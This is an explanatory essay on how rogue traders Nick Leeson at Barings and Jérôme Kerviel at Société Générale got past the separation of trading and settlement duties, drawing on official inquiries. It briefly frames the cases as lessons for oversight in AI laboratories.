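# Rogue traders who got past the division between trading and settlement: Leeson, Kerviel and the lessons for AI labs

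## How a trade is executed, recorded and settled, and why the tasks are divided

A rogue trader is an employee of a bank or similar firm who makes unauthorised bets in the market and hides them from the firm. Two of the best-known are Nick Leeson and Jérôme Kerviel. Leeson ran the Singapore futures office of Barings, a British merchant bank, and had lost £827 million by the time the bank collapsed in February 1995. Closing his positions raised the total to £927 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, left it with a loss of €4.9 billion in January 2008, according to *Mission Green* (2008), the report by the bank's own inspectors.

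One person could run up such a loss unnoticed because separation of duties was missing or failed. Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no one person can both carry it out and hide an error or fraud in it. Leeson's office did not do this, while Kerviel's bank did, at least on the organisation chart, but he got past it. AI laboratories have a similar design problem, since the person who changes a model may also be the person who tests it or explains an odd entry in the logs. To understand what happened at the banks, readers first need to know what happens to a trade after the trader has made it.

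### From order to payment

The buyer of a futures contract on a share index gains when the index rises and loses when it falls. Only cash changes hands, not shares. Suppose (the figures here are all invented) each contract gains or loses £10 for every point the index moves, the index stands at 6,000, and a trader buys 100 contracts. The position is worth 6,000 × £10 × 100, or £6 million.

The trader works in the front office, the staff who make trades. To buy, he sends an order to an exchange, which finds a seller. A clearing house then steps between the buyer and the seller, who have almost nothing more to do with each other. It becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, in the words of the *Futures Glossary* published by the CFTC, the US regulator of futures markets. The clearing house therefore keeps its own record of who holds what, which the trader cannot edit.

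Somebody also has to enter the trade in the firm's own records. The firm uses these records to calculate its position, its risk and the trader's profit. All three will be wrong if someone leaves out a trade or enters a fictitious one that no outside party agreed to.

Back-office staff then confirm the trade with the other party, settle it and reconcile the records. To confirm a trade, they get the other party's agreement to its details, independently of the trader. The Association of Corporate Treasurers describes the usual arrangement for a currency deal, in which outside software matches the dealer's entry against the bank's and reports the result to both sides. For a future, a statement from the clearing house or the broker serves as confirmation. Private contracts between two firms are harder to confirm, because the other party's reply may be the only outside evidence that the trade exists,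 and it can arrive late. Under the market practice that Société Générale described, firms confirmed a trade with a distant start date only a few days before that date. Trades between two companies in the bank's own group needed no confirmation; instead, accountants compared the two sets of books once a month.

Money, by contrast, moves at once. Margin is the cash or securities that a clearing house requires against possible losses on open futures positions. Initial margin is a deposit of, say, £3,000 a contract, so £300,000 supports the £6 million position. At the end of each day, the exchange sets a settlement price, which is the same for everyone, as CME Group's *Mark-to-Market* explains. The clearing house collects the day's losses from those who lost and pays the money to those who gained. This daily payment is called variation margin, and firms bank it "in cash every day", as CME Group's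 *Money Calculations for Futures and Options* puts it. When prices are volatile, the clearing house may require payment within an hour of asking, according to the Institute for Financial Markets.

Settlement is the exchange of money and securities that completes a trade. A future settles in daily instalments, so a loss on it becomes a demand for cash within a day, at a price the trader does not set. Before the reforms that followed the financial crisis of 2007–2008, most private forward contracts had no official daily price, so a loss or gain on one could stay in the books for months as a calculation, with no cash changing hands.

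Good practice is to have two people handle each payment. In the Association of Corporate Treasurers' procedure, a back-office manager approves the payment and an administrator releases it to a bank account fixed in advance.

The last step is reconciliation, the comparison of two records of the same trades or cash to find differences. The back office compares its cash with the bank statement, and its positions and profits with those the front office reports. Differences are constant, and most have innocent causes, such as a mistyped quantity or a new client who is not yet in the database. The Global Treasurer's *Value of Robust Back Office Operations* gives as typical examples a confirmation for a trade nobody recorded and a trade booked under a temporary name. Someone then has to explain each difference. At Société Générale, staff did this monthly for differences between the front office's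 figures and the accounts. They classed each one as a difference in what the two systems covered, a difference in method, or a "residual" with a one-off reason, a class broad enough to include almost any difference.

Many banks also have a middle office, whose staff check traders' positions, results and records daily. The Reserve Bank of India's *Guidelines on exchange traded Interest Rate Futures* call for a middle office independent of the trading room. At Société Générale, middle-office agents reported to the operations division, outside the front office, but their duties were less clearly separated from trading. The agent who served a trader helped with paperwork, including the recording of trades, and also ran the first checks on that trader's results and positions.

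### The five tasks

A trade thus involves five tasks: executing it, recording it, confirming it, paying for it, and explaining any discrepancy. Two weeks after Barings fell, a Treasury minister told Parliament that the Bank of England would generally expect banks to handle "authorisation, execution, valuation, reconciliation, custody and recording" separately (Hansard, 1995). That list does not include explaining discrepancies. Reconciliation finds a discrepancy, but the bank must still decide whose explanation to believe, and a trader who is allowed to supply that explanation has a good deal of power even if he never handles the money.

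The tasks are divided to make problems harder to hide. *Operational risk* (2026), the current guidelines from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the international body of bank supervisors, says that if one person or team holds conflicting duties and no second person has to act alongside them, the result may be "concealment of losses, errors or other inappropriate actions". The Association of Corporate Treasurers' *Segregation of duties* says the front office does the deal, the back office settles the money, and neither does the other's job.

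A bank can put trading and settlement in separate departments without achieving the effect that defines separation of duties. This happens if a trader who is barred from making payments still writes the entries that the payment staff rely on and still explains them when they look odd.

Dividing the tasks also costs money, because it takes more people to do the same work. The Association of Corporate Treasurers acknowledges that in smaller companies, finance or operational staff also do some front-office or back-office jobs.

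### Where a £50,000 loss goes

Suppose the index falls 50 points on the day of the purchase. Each contract loses 50 × £10, or £500, and the 100 contracts lose £50,000. Suppose also that the trader had no authority to buy them and left them out of the firm's records, hoping to sell at a profit before anyone checked.

If other people do the remaining tasks, he can hide the loss only until about the next morning, when the clearing house asks for £50,000. The clerk who receives the demand finds 100 contracts on the clearing house's statement but none in the firm's books. The clerk needs a second signature to release the money, and neither signatory works for the trader. They will probably ask him about it, and he may well lie, but they can check his story against the statement. The firm records the £50,000 as a loss. Had he recorded the purchase honestly, the middle office would have found the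 loss even sooner, in its daily calculation of his results.

If the trader also runs the back office, the same demand arrives and the same clerk notices the mismatch, but the trader decides how to record it. He tells the clerk to book the 100 contracts to an error account, where firms hold mistaken trades until someone corrects them, and to enter the £50,000 as margin advanced on behalf of a client. In the accounts, cash falls by £50,000 and the amount clients owe the firm rises by £50,000, so profit does not change.

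The firm's records now match every outside record. The firm's books and the clearing house both show 100 contracts, and the bank statement confirms that £50,000 went out. Only the label is false, since no client owes the money. To discover this, someone outside the trader's control would have to ask which client it was. If the index drops another 50 points the next day, the imaginary debt grows to £100,000. The trader can hide the loss for as long as someone keeps providing cash, and has a strong reason to keep the position open, because a recovery in the index would wipe out the debt before anyone had asked about it.

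A trader who does not control the back office can instead record the real purchase and enter a fictitious sale of the same size, as a private contract that pays out next month. The two cancel in the firm's records, so the firm appears to have no exposure, and the £50,000 loss on the real contracts is offset by a £50,000 gain on the false one. The back office still pays the clearing house £50,000, but nobody is alarmed that no money has come in from the false sale, because none is due yet. The supposed buyer has never heard of the trade and would not confirm it, so the trader must delete the entry before anyone asks the buyer, and replace it with another. He also needs an explanation ready for anyone who notices the deletions.

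### Why a large position can look riskless

In both banks the sums grew far beyond £50,000, but their size alone did not expose the two men, partly because large positions were normal in their jobs.

Leeson's authorised business was arbitrage, the simultaneous purchase and sale of the same or equivalent contracts in two markets to profit from a gap in price. The Reserve Bank of Australia describes it as "switching" between the Singapore and Osaka futures exchanges. To continue the invented example, suppose a trader buys 100 contracts at 6,000 on one exchange and sells 100 at 6,002 on another. If the index falls and both prices meet at 5,950, the purchase loses £50,000 and the sale gains £52,000, a profit of £2,000. The profit would be the same if the index rose instead. The risk and the profit are both very small, so anyone who wants to make £200,000 from such a gap has to trade 10,000 contracts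 on each exchange, a position of about £600 million on either side.

On that scale, a 50-point fall means a £5 million payment to one clearing house, while the matching gain arrives at a different one. A manager who believes in the arbitrage therefore expects huge positions and frequent requests for cash. Without one side of the pair, the trader has a directional position, which gains or loses as the market moves because nothing offsets it. An arbitrage and a directional position look the same in the records of the exchange where the remaining side is held. The Reserve Bank of Australia makes this point about Barings, where "exceptionally large (though theoretically riskless) positions" camouflaged the real ones.

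Arbitrage should not produce large profits quickly, so such profits can reveal that a trader is using it to disguise other trades. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision now lists unusually high returns from a supposedly low-risk activity as a possible sign that someone has breached a control.

Kerviel's official work involved hedging, which means taking one position to cancel the risk of another. His desk sold clients turbo warrants, a kind of option that lapses if a price crosses a set barrier, and bought the underlying shares or index exposure to cover what the bank might owe. A bank that hedges sets its limits on the risk left after the offsets, and Société Générale limited the net position of Kerviel's whole desk to €125 million. This is a sensible way to measure risk if the offsets are real, but a fictitious offset lowers the measured figure just as much as a real one.

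### What each trader controlled

Leeson was head trader and general manager in Singapore, and the Reserve Bank of Australia wrote that he "effectively controlled both sides of the trading operation". Kerviel never controlled settlement, but he could make entries in the front-office system. He cancelled false trades before they reached confirmation or settlement and answered the questions that followed.

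| Task | Leeson at Barings | Kerviel at Société Générale |
|---|---|---|
| Execute | Yes | Yes |
| Record | Yes, through the back office he ran | Yes, in the front-office system |
| Confirm | Yes, through the back office he ran | No |
| Pay | Yes, with money that came mostly from London | No |
| Explain a discrepancy | Yes | He gave the answers; other staff decided whether to accept them |

The obvious remedy for what happened at Barings is to stop traders from running the back office. Société Générale had already done this, so its case is harder to learn from.

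### The evidence and its slants

Most of what the public knows about Barings comes from official inquiries, above all the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). The Bank of England had supervised Barings, so its own conduct was in question. Its Governor nevertheless chaired the board, and three of its officials sat on it, as The Independent's *Barings dealer's £1m boast* reported at the time. A hostile journal article, *‘The Old Lady and the Alchemist’ or ‘The Collapse of Barings’*, accused the report of "gallantly refusing to criticise The Old Lady", the Bank's nickname.

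The Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, had the board's independent members review the regulators' role separately, with help from outside the Bank. He told Parliament that they had found an error of judgment, an unacceptable delay of almost two years and a lack of rigour at the Bank (Hansard, 1995). Missing evidence was a worse problem. Leeson declined to co-operate and legal obstacles kept documents in Singapore, so the board could not determine his motives or whether he acted alone.

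The most detailed source on Kerviel is Société Générale, the bank that employed him. Its inspectors had better access to the emails and trading records than anyone outside, but the bank had an obvious interest in portraying him as a lone, ingenious liar. The inspectors did criticise his managers and list controls that the bank should have had but lacked. However, they limited their conclusions on the failure of controls to his desk and its immediate surroundings. They also could not question his trading assistant, because of the criminal investigation, or his former manager, who had left.

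In court, an opposing side can challenge such accounts, but the court decides only the charge or claim before it, which seldom includes whether a different control would have caught the fraud. Comparisons with other rogue traders include only schemes that came to light, usually because they lost a great deal, so they miss traders whose hidden bets paid off and who then closed them quietly. Formal models of divided control give exact answers, but only under their assumptions, which often include that the people on either side of the divide do not collude. Experiments can test directly whether people collude, but the volunteers have far less to lose than Leeson or Kerviel did.

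## Barings: what the inquiries found about a trader who ran his own settlement

Leeson came to control both trading and settlement at Barings without anyone planning it. The bank sent him to Singapore in 1992 to run settlement, according to Kuprianov (1995), in *Derivatives Debacles*. He then passed the exchange's examinations, began to trade and rose to head trader and general manager, while keeping charge of the settlement staff. At first his superiors saw no need to divide the work, because the office would only carry out orders that other Barings companies placed for their clients. By early 1993 that reason no longer held, because he was also trading with Barings' own money, as Brown and Steenbeek recount in *Doubling*, a study of his trading strategy.

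Two official inquiries investigated what followed. The Board of Banking Supervision reported in London in July 1995. Singapore's finance minister appointed two inspectors, Michael Lim and Nicky Tan of the accountants Price Waterhouse, whose report came out on 17 October, according to the National Library Board's *Collapse of Barings*. The inquiries gave similar accounts of Leeson's methods but disagreed about his managers.

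### Account 88888

On 3 July 1992, two days after his office began trading on the Singapore International Monetary Exchange (SIMEX), Leeson opened an account numbered 88888. It was an error account in the office's own system. Traders normally close the position in such an account every day and count the gain or loss in that day's profit. Leeson booked many trades there in the first month. Brown and Steenbeek report that Lim and Tan concluded from the number of trades that he could never have meant the account only for errors.

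*Not Just One Man*, an unsigned case study that reprints tables and passages from the board's report, says that SIMEX's system listed the same account as a client account of Barings in London. The exchange therefore assumed the positions belonged to a customer, while anyone who found them in Singapore would assume they were mistakes awaiting correction.

Around 8 July Leeson had a systems consultant, Edmund Wong, remove account 88888 from the daily reports that the office sent electronically to London. The margin file, which still went to London, continued to include the account, and the two inquiries later drew different lessons from this.

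Leeson moved losses into account 88888 mainly through cross trades. In a cross trade, a member of the exchange matches a buyer and a seller of the same contract from among its own accounts. It may do this only after calling out the price three times on the trading floor without another member taking it up. Leeson matched account 88888 with account 92000, where Barings' Japanese securities company booked its arbitrage in futures on the Nikkei 225, an index of large Japanese companies. The trades looked genuine and took place at the market price, but he then told the settlement staff to change the price in the books.

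In one of the board's examples, Leeson bought 6,984 contracts for account 88888 from account 92000 on 20 January 1995 at 18,950. At ¥500 a point, they were worth ¥66,173 million. His staff recorded the purchase at an average price of 19,019, or ¥66,413 million. The records therefore showed account 92000 receiving ¥240 million more than it had, and account 88888 paying ¥240 million more. The staff also split the purchase into several smaller trades at different prices, so that colleagues in Tokyo would think they were separate arbitrage deals made over the day. Five cross trades between 20 and 26 January moved a net ¥2,245 million, roughly £14 million, into the arbitrage account.

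Lim and Tan found several variations, which Brown and Steenbeek summarise. About thirty seconds before the market closed, Leeson would move unhedged positions out of the Tokyo and London accounts and into 88888, so that the day's reports to those offices showed no exposure. At other times his staff recorded transfers that nobody had made. They also entered fictitious trades in the evening and reversed them the next morning, which shrank the overnight position in the office's books and, through them, in SIMEX's computer, so the exchange asked for less margin. A trader cannot edit a clearing house's records, but Leeson could influence them because he also ran the settlement office that reported to the clearing house.

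According to Gleeson and Eisenhammer (1995), in *Errors that let Leeson ruin bank*, the administrators who took over the failed bank found that staff had standing instructions to shred one copy of the account's statement and give Leeson the other. Lim and Tan also described a month-end entry that made the account's deficit appear as money due from a bank, which staff later reversed.

### How the loss grew

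The board's figures, as *Not Just One Man* reproduces them, set the profits that Leeson reported beside what he had really made.

| Period | Reported profit | Actual result | Hidden loss at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8m | −£21m | £23m |
| 1994 | £28.5m | −£185m | £208m |
| January and February 1995 | £18.6m | −£619m | £827m |

Leeson carried over a loss of only £2 million from 1992, and until October 1993 he always won back what he lost. Brown and Steenbeek call his method doubling, in which the trader adds to a losing position as the price falls so that a single recovery will make up all the losses. In the simplest form, a gambler stakes 1, then 2, then 4, and so on. After *n* losses in a row he has lost 2ⁿ − 1, and he must stake 2ⁿ to finish one unit ahead. After ten, he is down 1,023 and must stake 1,024. Until a long losing run comes, the gambler's record shows steady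 gains and looks like skill. Brown and Steenbeek found that Leeson's last weeks of trading fitted this pattern. He expanded his position substantially when prices fell and sold some of it when they rose.

At the end of 1994, the hidden loss was about three-fifths of the group's recorded capital of roughly £350 million. The Reserve Bank of Australia thought Barings might have survived if someone had found the loss then. Eisenhammer (1995), in *Barings was warned twice about disaster*, reported evidence that the bank was already technically bankrupt by then, but the published figures do not support this.

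By then Leeson had bet heavily that the Nikkei index would stay steady. He had sold tens of thousands of options on it, which his mandate never allowed. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy at a fixed price, and a put option gives the right to sell at one. Leeson sold both together, with fixed prices mostly between 18,500 and 20,000. As long as the index stayed in that range, he could keep most of what the buyers had paid him. If it moved far in either direction, his possible loss had no limit.

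On 17 January 1995 an earthquake struck Kobe. The Nikkei closed that Friday at 18,950, slightly below its level on the day of the earthquake, and Leeson bought 10,814 futures contracts the same day. On Monday the index fell 1,000 points. Nobody knows whether Leeson bought because he thought the market had overreacted or because he wanted to push the index back up to protect his options. He was not hedging the options, since a hedge would have required him to sell. By 27 January he held 27,158 of the contracts that expired in March, and by 22 February more than twice as many. He also sold Japanese government bond futures, a bet that interest rates would rise.

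Leeson's strategy nearly worked for a while. The index recovered by more than 1,000 points, and by Kuprianov's account his cumulative loss on 6 February was £253 million, not much more than at the start of the year. Then the Nikkei fell again, and in the second half of February every market he held a position in moved against him. He lost another £574 million in three weeks. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, he lost a quarter of the eventual £927 million in a single day.

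At the end, Leeson held about 61,000 Nikkei contracts, worth $7 billion and equal to 49 per cent of all outstanding March contracts. He had also sold 70,892 options, as well as bond futures with a face value of nearly $20 billion. Managers believed he had sold 30,112 Nikkei contracts in Singapore and offset them with purchases in Osaka. Once investigators removed the trades he had made with himself, they found that he had instead bought 21,928 contracts in Singapore.

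### How London came to pay

Leeson had to cover his losses on futures in cash, and he had little of his own to send. Option buyers paid him premiums, but Lim and Tan found that SIMEX required a similar amount as margin on the options. So the money had to come from other Barings companies, mainly in London. They had sent a total of $354 million by the end of 1994 and $1.2 billion two months later. The later total was about £742 million, or twice the group's capital.

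Leeson had plausible reasons for asking London for margin money. Arbitrage on the scale he reported needed a lot of margin on two exchanges at once. He also told London that SIMEX was making "advance margin calls" during the trading day, and that clients in other time zones could not pay quickly enough. Barings had a policy of paying margin for clients and collecting from them later. Staff called the outstanding sum the top-up balance, and nobody set a limit on it, either for each client or in total.

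By 24 February, London had recovered from clients only about $50 million of the $540 million it had sent to cover their positions. The Chancellor described these payments to Parliament as more than £300 million of loans against about £31 million of collateral, and said the credit committee had never formally reviewed them (Hansard, 1995). The Singapore office had only one outside client of its own, and Barings could not have produced a list of the clients who owed it the £300 million.

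From November 1994 Singapore's margin requests were usually for a round sum in dollars, half for clients and half for Barings' own positions. The board considered it "beyond all possibility" that two independent sets of trades would need the same margin on most days. A clerk in Singapore knew the total and made up the breakdown to fit it.

Several people in London noticed. David Hughes, who managed the treasury department, said he had thought the split could not be right. Tony Hawes, the group treasurer, distrusted the figures but blamed poor book-keeping. Brenda Granger, who managed futures settlement, recalled joking that they should send "somebody's mother" to run the department, since Leeson was so busy. London kept paying, and the sum that Barings could not match to any client or position rose from £22 million at the end of 1993 to £306 million on 24 February 1995, according to the papers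 that Gleeson and Eisenhammer obtained.

### The checks that failed

Because Leeson ran settlement, four of the five tasks were compromised inside the Singapore office: recording, confirming, paying and explaining. Barings' internal auditors visited in July and August 1994, called his double role "an excessive concentration of powers", and warned that he could override the controls. They wanted him to give up the four duties that together let him control every task except execution: supervising the settlement staff, signing cheques, approving the reconciliations with SIMEX, and approving those with the bank.

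Simon Jones, the regional operations manager, told the auditors that Leeson would stop performing these functions "with immediate effect". Leeson gave up none of them, and no senior manager in London checked. The auditors also wanted an experienced person to run the Singapore back office. Senior managers replied that there was not enough work for a full-time treasury and risk manager, even with some compliance duties added. James Bax, the head of the region, did not accept until early February 1995 that somebody else should take over settlement.

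Lim and Tan found that an early draft of the audit report recommended comparing SIMEX's margin demands with the sums that other Barings companies had sent to Singapore. Leeson objected that this was cumbersome and unnecessary, and a senior manager supported him. The auditors dropped the recommendation, reassured by their belief that those companies did their own reconciliations, but none did. The hidden loss at that time was somewhere between the previous December's £23 million and the following December's £208 million, so the comparison would have come in time to save the bank.

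Barings' managers disagreed about who supervised Leeson. He reported to local managers on administration and to managers in London or Tokyo on the products he traded. Bax thought that Leeson answered to London on both trading and settlement, and Jones thought his own role was purely administrative. Mary Walz, who ran equity derivatives in London, said that Fernando Gueler in Tokyo supervised Leeson day to day, but Gueler said he had heard in October 1994 that London would take over. A source told the South China Morning Post that Tokyo had wanted to give up the job: "We did not want to take responsibility for the things Nick was doing." The change put Leeson under a part of the group with far less experience of what he traded. The Chancellor told Parliament that nobody accepted responsibility for Leeson throughout 1994. In early 1995 the London committee that monitored the group's risks told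 him to reduce his positions but did nothing to make sure that he complied.

Leeson's reported profits should have prompted questions even without a supervisor. At one point managers acknowledged that his arbitrage produced over 60 per cent of Barings' worldwide derivatives revenue. In 1994 the group that included his activities earned five times what it had planned. Any firm can exploit a price gap between two open exchanges, so somebody needed to ask why better-capitalised rivals were not doing the same. Senior managers instead supplied their own explanation, so Leeson did not have to lie. They credited good communication between Barings' offices and a large flow of client orders. Peter Baring, the chairman, concluded that "it is not actually terribly difficult to make money in the securities business". Most senior managers assumed that the money came from the Nikkei, although Leeson had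 reported about five times as much from bond futures.

The control over payments failed in London, where Leeson had no authority. *Not Just One Man* points out that staff there could have applied SIMEX's method for calculating margin to the positions he reported, and would have found that he was asking for far more than the exchange required. They could have done this without his cooperation or a visit to Singapore. Duties were divided here, since Leeson requested the money and other people released it, but those people habitually did so without checking.

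For a futures trader, outside confirmation of positions comes from the exchange, which for Leeson was SIMEX. *Not Just One Man* and Eisenhammer describe two queries from SIMEX about account 88888. On 5 January 1995 the exchange asked about a margin shortfall of about $100 million. Unsatisfied, it wrote to Jones on 11 January, naming the account, giving an initial margin requirement of more than $342 million, and saying that Barings appeared to have broken the exchange's rules by paying a customer's margin. A manager other than Leeson now had an outside record of the hidden position. Jones let Leeson draft the reply and sent no copy to the heads of operations in London, so Leeson could still explain the position away.

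SIMEX might have pressed harder. *Simex Audit Division Came Close To Collaring Leeson, Says Report* reports Lim and Tan's view that the exchange could have picked up signs of irregularity. On 27 January the Bank for International Settlements, the central banks' bank, telephoned London about rumours that Barings could not meet its margin calls. According to the Herald, the call "apparently caused little concern". Managers believed that every position was matched by an opposite one in Osaka, and that outsiders could see only one side.

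The external auditors came closest to exposing Leeson. In January 1995 Coopers & Lybrand's Singapore office found that ¥7,778 million, about £50 million, was missing. Leeson claimed that an American firm, Spear, Leeds & Kellogg, owed it. In one version he had arranged an options deal between that firm and a French bank, and in another someone had paid the wrong party. He backed his story with forged documents, including a faxed confirmation headed "Nick and Lisa" because he had sent it from his home fax machine. The auditors accepted paper confirmation from Leeson himself and passed the Singapore office's controls as satisfactory. The Chancellor found that hard to reconcile with one man running both trading and settlement. The board thought that better tests in London would probably have exposed the unsupported funding requests, though the 1994 audit there was still unfinished when the bank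 fell. Judges later had to divide the blame between the auditors and the directors.

### Where London and Singapore disagreed

The inquiries' most quoted disagreement is over what London could see. The board emphasised that Leeson had suppressed account 88888 in the reports to London. Lim and Tan emphasised that details of margin calls on all the Singapore trades had gone to Baring Securities, the group's securities company, every day for as long as the office existed. One headline read *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*. WatersTechnology's *Report Reveals Baring's Contac System Delivered Details Of Leeson's Trades* added that the company had electronic access to those details through Singapore's settlement system.

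The two inquiries differ less on the facts than this suggests. The Chancellor, presenting the board's findings, also said that some information about the account was available in London and that nobody had analysed it. Both inquiries found that Leeson had not hidden the account from the margin file. A reader of the file could not have learned from the margin figures that the trades were unauthorised, but would have had enough reason to telephone about an account that London did not recognise and whose margin requirement grew into the hundreds of millions of dollars.

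The inquiries differed mainly over whether senior managers had been honest. The board blamed poor controls and confused management, and said only that it could not rule out that Leeson had acted with others. Lim and Tan alleged that Peter Norris, the chief executive of the investment bank, and Bax had played down the missing £50 million and discouraged independent investigation of it. Both men denied this, but the inspectors were "unable to accept their denials", according to The Independent's *Cover-up sealed the fate of Barings*. They noted that Norris denied a long meeting with Leeson in February that several witnesses confirmed, and they called part of Bax's sworn evidence false.

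The evidence that managers knew about account 88888 before Leeson fled varies in strength. The witness testimony is strong evidence, as is the fact that senior managers twice told committees in London that the £50 million was merely an "operational error". The inspectors, Lim and Tan, also stressed that managers who had missed the account for three years found it within hours of his flight. This is weaker evidence, because staff could search Leeson's files freely once he had gone, and finding the account quickly shows only that it was easy to find. Lim and Tan partly conceded this when they called knowledge of the account "hardly crucial", since any serious inquiry would have uncovered it. They had to conjecture Norris's motive, suggesting that he had taken over the securities company after losses of £11 million under his predecessor and would not have wanted a larger failure to come out.

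The Singapore report has the advantage of drawing on key evidence that the Bank of England had not received, according to Eisenhammer and Hellier. But Singapore had its own reputation to protect. Lim and Tan criticised SIMEX for taking Barings' assurances at face value, yet their report never discussed the role of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank. They put most of the blame on a foreign regulator and on a foreign bank's "institutional incompetence", a phrase quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Barings management blamed for collapse*.

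The two accounts imply different lessons about controls. If the board is right, better procedures would have given managers the facts, and the managers would have acted on them. If the inspectors are right, by late January the people entitled to judge Leeson's explanations preferred not to know the truth, and clearer reporting lines would not have changed that. But the inspectors' account covers only the last few weeks. Lim and Tan's evidence for the previous two and a half years shows neglect, much as the board's does.

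### The Bank of England's own part

Three days after the board reported, Lord Eatwell, speaking for the Labour opposition, told the House of Lords that the collapse had required Leeson's concealed trading, a failure of management, and a serious failure of regulation by the Bank of England. According to Hansard, he wanted an independent review and asked, "Is the Bank part of the solution or part of the problem?" His worry was fair because the Governor chaired the inquiry, although its independent members had reviewed the regulators separately and the report addressed seventeen recommendations to the Bank.

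This is a weak objection to the report as a whole. Lim and Tan had no wish to spare the Bank, which they accused of obstructing them, yet they described the same account, false entries and unchecked payments. The findings on how Leeson hid his losses therefore don't depend on trusting the Governor.

The Bank of England was itself one of the checks on Barings' payments. Banks normally had to tell it before taking on any exposure above 25 per cent of their capital. In 1993 a Bank official gave Barings an informal concession on this limit without consulting his superiors, and the Bank took almost two years to reimpose it. The Bank had also agreed to supervise Barings' bank and its securities company as one, which weakened control over the money going to Singapore. The Board of Banking Supervision said it could not determine whether the delay over the limit contributed to the collapse.

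That uncertainty is convenient for the Bank. The limit was a quarter of £350 million, or less than £90 million. According to The Independent, Lim and Tan found that even the inaccurate figures Barings filed for the last quarter of 1994 showed it over the limit. In the Bank's defence, those figures were badly wrong, and Barings' managers would have told a regulator who asked about them that the positions were hedged, because they believed it themselves. Still, enforcing the limit would have forced Barings to explain, before the earthquake, why exchanges in Asia held so much of its capital, and a panel with no connection to the Bank would probably have said so.

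### Would a separate head of settlement have been enough?

If Barings had changed nothing except to put a competent person other than Leeson in charge of settlement in Singapore, London would still have paid whatever Singapore asked for. But that person would have received SIMEX's statements and seen account 88888 on them. They would also have booked cross trades at the price on the floor, which would have ended the false profits, and without those Leeson would have had no reputation to protect him.

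Something like this experiment took place in the scheme's last three weeks. In early February 1995 Hawes flew to Singapore with Tony Railton, a settlement clerk from London. Railton stayed and tried to reconcile the books. He found a gap of $190 million, by Kuprianov's account, and spent over a week trying to get Leeson to discuss it. Leeson met him on 23 February, left after a few questions, and fled the country that evening. A clerk who did not work for Leeson had ended the scheme in under three weeks. If Railton had run settlement in Singapore from July 1992, it is hard to see how the account could have lasted until its losses became serious.

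Railton answered to London, whereas a head of settlement who reported to the general manager in Singapore would have reported to Leeson. That would have left Leeson in charge of the records. Lim and Tan wrote that he "dominated staff" and that they did his bidding, and the brokers who carried out the large transfers said they had merely followed instructions.

London's record in those months gives no assurance that it would have acted on a warning. Its settlement and treasury staff were already independent of Leeson and controlled the money, yet they paid his requests even though they knew the breakdown made no sense. Jones was also independent of him, but gave him SIMEX's letter to answer. If Singapore had reported a discrepancy in 1994, London already had several others that it was attributing to sloppy book-keeping. Another might have prompted it to act, especially with an account number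 attached.

In the reverse case, Leeson stays in charge of both trading and settlement, but London refuses any request for funds that it cannot match to a position or a named client. He could still have hidden the small losses of 1992 and most of 1993. By the end of 1993, though, his main problem was finding cash for margin, and without it he could not have kept doubling his bets. He would have had to close his positions or default on SIMEX, with a loss in the tens of millions of pounds, or perhaps somewhat more, which Barings could have absorbed. The Independent quotes the board's judgment that the failure to investigate the transfers "played a major part in the collapse of Barings".

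A separate head of settlement would probably have caught Leeson sooner, provided they reported to someone other than Leeson, but a refusal to pay would have been more likely to save the bank. It also needed no new appointment, because Hawes and his colleagues already had the job of sending the money. They had doubts about the payments for months before anyone went to check.

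## Société Générale: how a trader without settlement powers hid his positions

Barings' staff in London paid for positions they could not identify, but Jérôme Kerviel recorded his real futures trades in Société Générale's books. The margin that clearing houses demanded therefore matched what the bank expected to pay, and back-office staff who did not work for him checked the sums and paid them. He then added false trades that made the risk seem to vanish and hid the profit or loss. He needed only the front office's recording system to do this.

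The fullest account of Kerviel's methods is the report that Société Générale's own General Inspection department finished on 20 May 2008. Three independent directors adopted its findings and declared the causes and size of the losses "completely identified", in Société Générale's *Report of the Board of Directors to the General Shareholders Meeting* (2008). The directors had hired the accounting firm PwC to help them, but the firm wrote that it had neither investigated the fraud nor formally reviewed the inspectors' work (PwC, 2008). The bank also had money at stake, which is a reason to check the evidence for each finding. According to a report to a prosecutor described by Mediapart, the bank had an interest in showing that the fraud was complex, because it risked €2,197 million in extra tax.

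### Kerviel's authorised job

Kerviel joined the bank in 2000 and spent five years in its middle offices, according to Société Générale's *Explanatory note about the exceptional fraud* (2008), published three days after the bank announced the loss. The bank said he became a trader in 2005, although the inspectors later found e-mails from as early as November 2004 about his intraday bets. It also said he had a very good understanding of all its processing and control procedures. He mainly needed his middle-office experience to know when each check happened and which entries nobody would look at before a given date.

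Kerviel worked on an eight-person desk called Delta One Listed Products. His main task was market making in turbo warrants, which means continuously quoting a price at which the bank would buy and another at which it would sell. A client who buys a turbo pays little more than the gap between the current price of a share or index and a fixed price in the warrant, and the bank finances the rest. For example, if a share trades at €100 and the fixed price is €90, the client pays about €10 and the bank buys the share for €100 as its hedge. If the share price falls to a barrier level set in the warrant, the warrant lapses and the bank sells the share.

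After the client's position lapses and before the trader sells the hedge, the hedge no longer offsets anything. Société Générale's inspectors found that some of Kerviel's hidden bets grew out of client business in much this way. He took futures to cover a client's position, kept them after that position had ended, and entered false trades to hide the remaining exposure.

In July 2007 Kerviel added a second authorised activity, arbitrage on turbos that rival banks had priced badly. He would buy a rival's turbo one day and sell futures against it. If the market opened sharply lower the next morning, the turbo lapsed, but he could buy the futures back at a profit. Société Générale's inspectors rebuilt these deals trade by trade and estimated that he made about €3 million from them in 2007, although he had declared €25 million. His total declared profit rose from €7 million in 2006 to €43 million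 in 2007. Neither of his authorised activities called for large bets on the market's direction.

### Three kinds of false entry

Most of Kerviel's false entries were fictitious purchases or sales that offset his real positions in the records, so the desk appeared to stay within its €125 million limit. Société Générale's inspectors counted 947 of these.

That count is an inference, though a reasonable one. The inspectors started from the trades Kerviel had cancelled and picked out those whose amounts, instruments and counterparties made it almost certain they were false. They acknowledged that the list might be incomplete. It may also include some honest mistakes, because 358 of the trades had a blank counterparty field, which can result from a booking error.

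Offsetting trades hide a position while it is open. Once Kerviel had closed a position, he had only the profit or loss left to hide. A single false trade would have created an apparent position of its own, so he entered a false purchase and a false sale of the same quantity at different prices, at least one of them away from the market price. The inspectors counted 115 such transactions.

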